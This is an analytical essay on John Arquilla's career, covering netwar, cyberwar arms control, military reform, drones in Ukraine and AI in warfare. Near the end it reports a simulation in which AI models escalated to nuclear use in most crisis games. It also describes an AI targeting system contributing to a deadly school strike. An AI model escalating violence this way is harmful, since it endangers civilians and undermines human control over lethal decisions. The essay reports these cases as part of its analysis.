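Hamre confirmed some of this in an interview, PBS Frontline's *john hamre* (2003). He compared cyber techniques to jamming an enemy's radar but would not give details, because the subject had been classified. He also said officials had thought a lot about how much more the United States depended on computers than its opponents did. Arquilla called cyber methods "essential to the high performance of the air campaign," but Hamre trusted them less. Planners can prepare to bomb a power plant with confidence because it never moves, while a computer network may change before anyone attacks it.

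In the preface to *Bitskrieg*, Arquilla promised to reveal why the same campaign "did so little damage to Serbian forces." That could be true even if the praise is deserved, because confusing the air defenses helps pilots survive but does not help them find tanks hidden in a wood. The extent of the damage is also disputed. Serbian generals admitted losing 13 tanks, while NATO's review counted 93 hit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* rejects the idea that the Yugoslav army escaped unscathed, though the association that publishes the magazine promotes air power.

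The claim that Arquilla helped develop offensive cyber weapons has a weaker basis. It comes from Roger Harris's *Join the U.S. Hacker Corps; see the world* (2003), a newspaper column on a talk Arquilla gave to about three dozen people in Ventura County, California. The talk was about recruiting hackers to defend the country instead of jailing them. Harris mentioned the weapons only in passing, without giving a source or quoting Arquilla about them.

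Harris may have misread FRONTLINE's interview with Arquilla, which was published six months before Harris's column. He quoted the interview elsewhere in the column, and its introduction says that Arquilla "discusses some of the offensive cyber tactics" used in the same three wars that Harris named. Harris could easily have taken this to mean that Arquilla developed weapons. Secret work of that kind can't be ruled out, but the column is not evidence of it.

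### The meeting with Russian experts

*Moving Beyond the Cold War* (2015) contains Arquilla's fullest account of the first Russian-American meeting of cyber experts, which he placed a few years before 1998. The Russians had asked for the meeting and sent a delegation led by a four-star admiral. They wanted a way to avoid hostile "incidents in cyberspace," and Arquilla thought the admiral had in mind the agreements that keep warships from provoking each other at sea. They also suggested that countries promise not to use cyber weapons aggressively or against civilians.

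Arquilla found this sensible and recommended further talks in his report on the meeting. The Pentagon "hooted down" the idea, he wrote. Officials there thought the Russians were afraid and were stalling because they were so far behind.

Arquilla's accounts of his role differ. In 2003 he told FRONTLINE that he was "asked to chair a meeting" with Russia's leading cyber warfare experts. In 2015 he wrote that he was "on the American team." He may have been both chairman and team member, or he may have been describing different meetings.

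There is better outside evidence for the American attitude than for the meeting. *US, Russia begin talks on cyberspace security* (2009), which relayed a New York Times story, described that year's talks as a significant change after years in which the United States had rejected Russian approaches. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, wrote in his foreword to *Bitskrieg* that Arquilla had argued for negotiations in the 1990s "to no avail." Panetta was in government for part of that decade, but he was introducing a friend's book and did not claim to have seen the report.

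Arquilla also helped investigate Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into Defense Department computers that began in 1998. He told FRONTLINE that most of the stolen material had been waiting at a printer, unencrypted and outside any secure firewall. Investigators had traced some of the activity to Moscow, but in 2003 he warned that someone elsewhere could have routed it through a Russian computer.

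### The Highlands Forum

The Highlands Forum is the best documented of Arquilla's advisory connections, because its founder, Richard O'Neill, described it in public. In 1994 O'Neill was a Navy captain whose job was to write strategy for the defense secretary on conflict in the information age. In *The Highlands Forum Process* (2001), a talk at Harvard, he said that he couldn't write it from inside the Pentagon, where people mostly told him what he already knew. In February 1995 he brought about a dozen people together at Carmel Highlands, on the Monterey peninsula. His superiors liked the discussion and made the forum permanent. Later meetings had up to thirty participants, including officials, science fiction writers, historians and business executives.

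According to the 2002 biographical note, Arquilla belonged to the forum from the start. In *Bitskrieg* he called it "our Highlands Forum." He also credited O'Neill with persuading senior Pentagon officials to support his work with Ronfeldt.

The forum made no formal recommendations, but it took up ideas that Arquilla and Ronfeldt were promoting. O'Neill's slide of findings from 1995 and 1996 included the claims that networks "have advantage over hierarchies" and that "netwar is conflict and crime at societal level." He said the early meetings greatly influenced how his office wrote its information warfare strategies. This is good evidence that ideas from Arquilla's circle reached the Pentagon, although O'Neill was promoting his own forum and many others took part in it.

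The journalist Nafeez Ahmed went further in *Why Google made the NSA* (2015). He wrote that the forum "incubated" much of Arquilla's work on networked warfare and so made it "integral to Pentagon strategy." His best evidence is the 1999 study of noopolitik, in which Arquilla and Ronfeldt thanked O'Neill for his support and forum members for their comments. But by their own account they coined "netwar" in 1992, and they published "Cyberwar Is Coming!" in 1993, well before the forum first met. The forum may have helped them develop their ideas and find readers, but the ideas cannot have begun there.

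### Donald Rumsfeld and the war on terror

Military Times lists Arquilla as a former adviser to Donald Rumsfeld, who was defense secretary from 2001 to 2006, but doesn't say when he advised him or on what. The biographical note from about 2008 says Rumsfeld used the idea of netwar several times to describe the fighting in Iraq, but doesn't mention Arquilla advising him. It does list a brief period on the Information Operations Task Force and longer work with special operations units on practical "field problems." MIT Technology Review (2006) called him a "Pentagon advisor" and one of the intellectuals behind "transformation," the program of military reform that Rumsfeld championed. He may well have advised the secretary, but these accounts don't show that he changed any of Rumsfeld's decisions.

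In *It Takes a Network* (2002), Arquilla publicly urged Washington to loosen its control over the war on terror and let police forces, soldiers and intelligence agencies share information directly. He called this "a lesson not yet learned at the top." In *9/11: Yesterday and tomorrow* (2003), he wrote that the country was not much safer than before the attacks and might face ten al-Qaedas within ten years.

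In March 2003 Arquilla told FRONTLINE that he was surprised at how many of his suggestions the military was adopting, and pointed to the Navy's new Network Warfare Command. The similarity between that name and "netwar" does not by itself show where the Navy got the idea. He thought the strongest resistance was in the Pentagon, where each service still guarded its control over buying its own technology.

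On September 18, 2008, after Rumsfeld had left office, Arquilla took the argument to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, in testimony again titled *It Takes a Network*. He described the struggle with al-Qaeda as an "organizational race" to build networks. He said the terrorists had been in it for two decades, while America and its allies had joined only seven years earlier and had competed "in fits and starts" since.

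## Books, commentary and the emeritus years, 2006–2026

From 2006 on, Arquilla wrote mainly alone and for a wider public. In much of this work he argued that the United States spends too much on big ships, bombers and divisions, and should build a military of many small, connected units.

### Books on Reagan, reform and military history

In *The Reagan Imprint* (2006), Arquilla credited Ronald Reagan with bringing down the Soviet Union by luring its leaders into an arms race they could not afford. Many historians give more weight to the failures of the Soviet economy and to Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions. Arquilla also feared that the military establishment had misunderstood Reagan's strategic ideas and might waste his achievement. According to *Arquilla, John 1954–*, the reviewer William Newmann admired Arquilla's "dispassionate, scholarly" treatment and ranked the book far above most others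 on Reagan. It is Arquilla's favorite among his books.

That same year Arquilla told an interviewer that the Pentagon was spending about $1.25 billion a day and that most of it was "misspent." *Arquilla big war toys make us weak* (2006) noted that he went further than other critics of expensive weapons, because he thought such weapons were likely to bring defeat.

In *Worst Enemy* (2008), Arquilla proposed cutting the Army, Navy and Air Force to 100,000 people each and the Marine Corps to 30,000. The United States then had about 1.4 million people on active duty. He also wanted to close the Pentagon, give the Navy 1,000 small ships and have the Air Force concentrate on supporting ground troops.

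In *Pentagon 2.0* (2008), the retired Marine colonel T.X. Hammes agreed with much of the diagnosis. He thought events had proved Arquilla and Ronfeldt right about netwar and shared Arquilla's doubts about strategic bombing, the attempt to win a war by striking the enemy's homeland. But he called the manpower figures "essentially a bumper sticker proposal." Under those figures, a thousand ships with crews of 100 would use the entire Navy and leave nobody ashore to recruit, train or supply them.

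Hammes also objected to Arquilla's account of history. Arquilla had presented China's winter 1950 offensive in Korea as a success for swarming, but China sent more than 380,000 men, organized in divisions and armies. Hammes added that Arquilla concentrated on killing insurgents and neglected the population that produces them. Arquilla's later praise for the outposts in Iraq partly answers this criticism, but he never answered the objection about numbers as well. The writer Clay Spinuzzi (2009), in *Reading :: Worst Enemy*, was kinder and found the analysis "even-handed and complex."

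In the Hoover Institution's *New rules of war with Hanson and Arquilla* (2010), Arquilla said that a networked force of small units would "scale up very nicely to fight the bigger wars."

*Insurgents, Raiders, and Bandits* (2011) traces irregular warfare through the careers of its commanders since the eighteenth century, from Robert Rogers, whose rangers fought for Britain in colonial North America, to the Chechen leader Aslan Maskhadov. Arquilla argues that these commanders did much to shape the modern world. A reviewer for the New York Journal of Books enjoyed the book, writing that it "reads less like history and more like an adventure story." Because it is about masters of irregular warfare, it can't show how often their methods work for anyone else.

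In *Why the Axis Lost* (2020), Arquilla returned to the subject of his dissertation, aggressors who lose. He attributed the defeat of Germany, Italy and Japan to their strategic errors, while other accounts emphasize the Allies' greater resources. The two explanations are hard to separate because two of Germany's worst errors, invading the Soviet Union and declaring war on the United States, are a large part of why its enemies had greater resources.

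### Two contested positions

In September 2009 *Wired* published a short article about Arquilla by Noah Shachtman, headlined "Go on the Cyberoffensive." Arquilla wanted the United States to use cyber attacks to stop other countries from going to war, including countries in South Asia. Pakistani writers objected. The website TechLahore wrote that *Wired* was making the case for cyber war against Pakistan and India.

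They had good reason to worry, because India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons. A general who loses contact with his forces during a crisis cannot tell whether American hackers are trying to calm things down or the enemy is about to strike first. He may decide to use his weapons before he loses them. Arquilla himself said in an August 2021 interview that retaliation was the worst response to a cyber attack, because the victim might blame the wrong country and because the United States has "the richest and softest set of targets in the world." Both points are also reasons not to launch a cyber attack first.

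In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting, Arquilla defended preemption and surveillance in *Foreign Policy*. He argued that governments can strike terrorists before an attack only with accurate information, so they should keep gathering "big data" to find "the small cells that bedevil our era."

Preemption needs good intelligence, which collecting everyone's data does not necessarily provide. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could find no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The board later judged another program, aimed at foreigners abroad, to be valuable. This suggests that the choice of targets matters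 more than the amount of data.

### *Bitskrieg*: encryption and arms control

*Bitskrieg* (2021) covers most kinds of cyber attack, including election interference and what Arquilla calls "strategic crime," such as ransomware and the theft of intellectual property. Its title, a play on blitzkrieg, refers to the use of cyberwar on the battlefield, which he thinks people neglect. Arquilla told Military Times that the United States was "grafting" information technology onto old ways of fighting, much as the French and British had parceled out their tanks and planes among existing forces.

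His best example of a battlefield cyber attack came from eastern Ukraine. He said insurgents there hacked an app that Ukrainian troops used to call in artillery, and so improved their own return fire. This effect is doubtful. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2016 that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had planted malware in such an app, and that Ukraine had lost 80% of its howitzers of the type concerned. CrowdStrike had used figures from a research institute, which said the company had misread them. CrowdStrike then cut its estimate to 15–20%, and Ukraine's defense ministry denied that hacking had caused the losses.

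Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a bigger test of Arquilla's ideas about cyberwar. In *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Jon Bateman found that cyber attacks may have helped the initial invasion a little but did negligible damage afterward. Radio jamming gave the Russians more of an advantage in the battle for Kyiv. This suggests that malicious software matters less in battle than Arquilla expected, but it doesn't refute him, because his definition of cyberwar is broad enough to include jamming.

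*Bitskrieg* offers three main remedies, the first for defense. The Diplomat quoted Arquilla as calling the United States "the world's most imbalanced cyber power," with terrific offensive capabilities and terrible defenses. He compares firewalls and antivirus programs to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the Germans went around in 1940. He would mostly replace them with strong encryption, so that stolen files are unreadable. He would also keep the data moving, under the slogan "data at rest are data at risk." Some would go to "the Cloud," meaning other people's computers, and some to "the Fog," meaning spare and little-known parts of an organization's own systems.

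Encryption protects a file from a thief who lacks the key, but it does much less against someone who logs in as an employee, because the system will decrypt the file for him. One of Arquilla's examples of poor defense was the theft of millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, which the government discovered in 2015. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, told Congress that encryption would not have helped, since the intruders had valid login credentials. Encryption also doesn't stop ransomware, which can lock up files whether or not the owner has encrypted them. Arquilla's advice to use strong encryption would still make many thefts less useful. But it would also make data collection harder for the agencies he defended in 2013, because criminals and terrorists can use the same encryption.

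Another remedy was arms control, which Arquilla had favored since his first meeting with Russian cyber experts in the 1990s. Inspectors cannot count cyber weapons as they count missiles, because the same computers and code serve both business and war. He therefore proposed that governments limit their use of cyber weapons rather than their possession of them. He had earlier suggested that they promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or use cyber weapons first. He modeled his approach on the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, whose ingredients are also widely available.

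The chemical convention is the better model. It defines weapons partly by purpose, so a country may keep chlorine to purify water but not to gas its enemies. Inspectors also visit chemical plants. The biological convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons program after signing it.

Cyber attacks are even easier to hide. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, described the worry that without adequate verification an adversary is likely to cheat, leaving the United States worse off for keeping its word. Proving who is responsible for an attack is also hard. In the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Agreements to Constrain Cyberconflict*, James Lewis, the earlier critic of cyberwar, pointed out that states can hire criminals and deny involvement. But Lewis agreed with Arquilla on an important point. He wrote that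 "cyberattack is a behavior rather than a technology," and thought treaties limiting the technology faced insurmountable difficulties.

Spying causes a further problem. Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control* argued that no country is likely to give up cyber espionage, because it works so well. Arquilla could reply that he wants to ban only attacks, not spying. But spies and saboteurs break into a power company's computers in much the same way, and the company may not know which it is dealing with until the power fails.

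Governments have since tried something close to Arquilla's idea. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American, Russian and Chinese experts agreed on voluntary rules, including one that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The attack on Ukraine's power supply came that December, and American prosecutors took almost five years to charge Russian military intelligence officers with it. Arquilla wrote in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the Russians were clearly not proposing agreements out of fear, since their defenses were much better than America's. He was probably right about that, but a government can also propose a rule it expects to break without punishment.

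### Small units and the war in Ukraine

The remaining proposal in *Bitskrieg*, which Arquilla had been making since the 1990s, was to replace "a few large things," such as aircraft carriers and bomber fleets, with "many small things" that are harder to find and can hit accurately from far away. He thought the Marines were closest to doing this.

When the Afghan government fell in August 2021, Arquilla said its "old-style national army" had collapsed "under the swarming attack of many small Taliban units." That is at best a partial explanation. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the most important cause was the decision to withdraw American troops and contractors, without whom the Afghans could not keep their aircraft flying.

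Ukraine seemed to offer much better evidence. In April 2022 the columnist Thomas Friedman asked Arquilla what he would tell Vladimir Putin. Arquilla said he would tell him to make peace, and that the Ukrainians were following three new rules of war. The first was that "many and small beats large and heavy," and his example was squads with smart weapons disrupting much larger formations. The second was that finding the enemy matters more than outflanking him. Civilians with smartphones were reporting where the Russians were, which gave Ukraine a big advantage. The third was that "swarming always beats surging," which he explained by saying that "war is not just a numbers game anymore," as quoted in the Oman Observer's *A free piece of advice for Putin* (2022).

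Small teams with antitank missiles destroyed many Russian vehicles that spring. But Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and their colleagues studied the first five months of the war for the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organization, and concluded that massed fire from two artillery brigades had blunted the attack on Kyiv. The smartphones fit this account well, because artillery needs someone to find its targets, but the small units are a less complete explanation for the result.

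Later fighting supported Arquilla on dispersal but not on numbers. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* found that cheap drones had made large columns of tanks and personnel carriers more vulnerable and less able to break through quickly. But Michael Horowitz, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, said the war in Ukraine had shown that "mass is back," with millions of drones in use. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calls this "precision mass" and expects factories to produce even more of it. An army of small units can therefore still depend on enormous quantities of equipment.

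*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, challenges the belief that Western countries can fight with more machines and fewer people. It argues that when both sides have similar technology and one is fighting for survival, each keeps escalating until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023 and planned to make a million in 2024. Russia had invaded with about 150,000 troops, a quarter of the number the Soviet Union used in 1968 against Czechoslovakia, a much smaller country that hardly fought back.

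The article relies heavily on historical analogies, and older wars may be a poor guide to what autonomous weapons can do. But Ukraine's decisions support the article's argument. In 2024, Ukraine lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of infantry, even while expanding its drone production.

Arquilla still sees the war in Ukraine as a success for small weapons. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026), an essay for *Noema* magazine, he wrote that AI-assisted drones were helping to hold off a far more numerous Russian army, which was gaining ground more slowly than the British did on the Somme in 1916. This is good evidence that drones help defenders. But an army that advances a few dozen meters a day is also fighting a war of attrition, in which numbers matter a great deal, and nothing in the war suggests that a country could safely cut its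 forces by three-quarters, as Arquilla proposed in 2008.

### AI and *The Troubled American Way of War*

In the third chapter of *Bitskrieg*, Arquilla considers AI both as a fighter and as a possible strategist. He calls the fighter "AI Jane," a partner for GI Joe. He told Military Times that AI would affect military affairs in this century as profoundly as aircraft had in the last, and that an AI arms race was already under way. In the preface he predicted very fast battles between networked swarms of AI-guided weapons, which a military slowed by computer viruses could quickly lose.

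Five years later he was more worried about how the United States was using the technology. In *The Troubled American Way of War*, Arquilla (2026) asks why the world's strongest military has failed about as often as it has succeeded since 1945. He argues that it became fixated on strategic air power, nuclear weapons and computer analysis, and neglected more useful innovations. He sees the growing reliance on AI as another reason to redesign American strategy. One bookseller gives April 24, 2026, as the publication date, while others give June.

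Arquilla's complaint about computer analysis is consistent with his earlier work on information. In 1993, he and Ronfeldt wanted information to help people near the fighting make their own decisions, which is different from having a headquarters computer produce lists of targets. It is harder to say whether better military methods would have changed the results in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at the think tank Defense Priorities, praised the book on its jacket for reminding readers of "the limits of military power when applied toward political aims." If those limits explain the two defeats, a redesigned military might have lost as well.

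In his *Noema* essay, Arquilla applied the argument to the American and Israeli air war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. On the first day, he wrote, a strike on an elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. He blamed a targeting system called Maven, which had used data from before the school opened, and the people who approved the strike without checking recent satellite images. The aircraft were hitting about 500 targets a day. Arquilla calculated that this left just under three minutes to consider each one, and that the Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds.

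His arithmetic shows only how often a target came up. If fifty teams were working at once, each could have spent more than two hours on a target. He is more convincing when he says that people under pressure tend to accept what the machine recommends. But outdated data can lead to deadly mistakes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used old maps and picked the wrong building.

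Arquilla is much more enthusiastic about AI that supports troops. Ukrainian operators often guide several drones to the battlefield and let AI take over for the final attack, which also helps if the enemy jams the radio link. He calls this "a quantum leap in tactical operations." He also cites a 2020 contest in which an AI program called Falco beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The simulator gave Falco perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have.

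This enthusiasm is hard to reconcile with his support for Pope Leo XIV, who in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) sought to prevent lethal weapons that take humans out of the decision. Arquilla would apply the principle to weapons of mass destruction and to the bombing of civilian infrastructure. He does not say that it should cover the Ukrainian drones, although they are the clearest example of what the pope opposes. In 1993 he and Ronfeldt had also wanted to keep people in charge of machines on the battlefield.

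Arquilla doubts AI most as a strategist. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, play 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Arquilla thinks this happened because AI has no moral horror of nuclear war. He also thinks the results support the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued in the 1980s that machines would never have the insight and moral judgment that come from consciousness. The results are a good reason to keep such models away from nuclear decisions, but they don't support Penrose. A model may escalate because of how its makers trained it or how the game rewards it, and neither would show that machines can never have insight or moral judgment.

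Arquilla proposes that all nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first and build that rule into any AI connected to systems that could authorize their use. He says verification would be no more complex than it is for chemical weapons. That seems optimistic. Inspectors can test a factory for chemicals, but few governments would let a rival read their nuclear command code, and any that did could change it as soon as the inspectors left. The promise is also easy to withdraw. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993.
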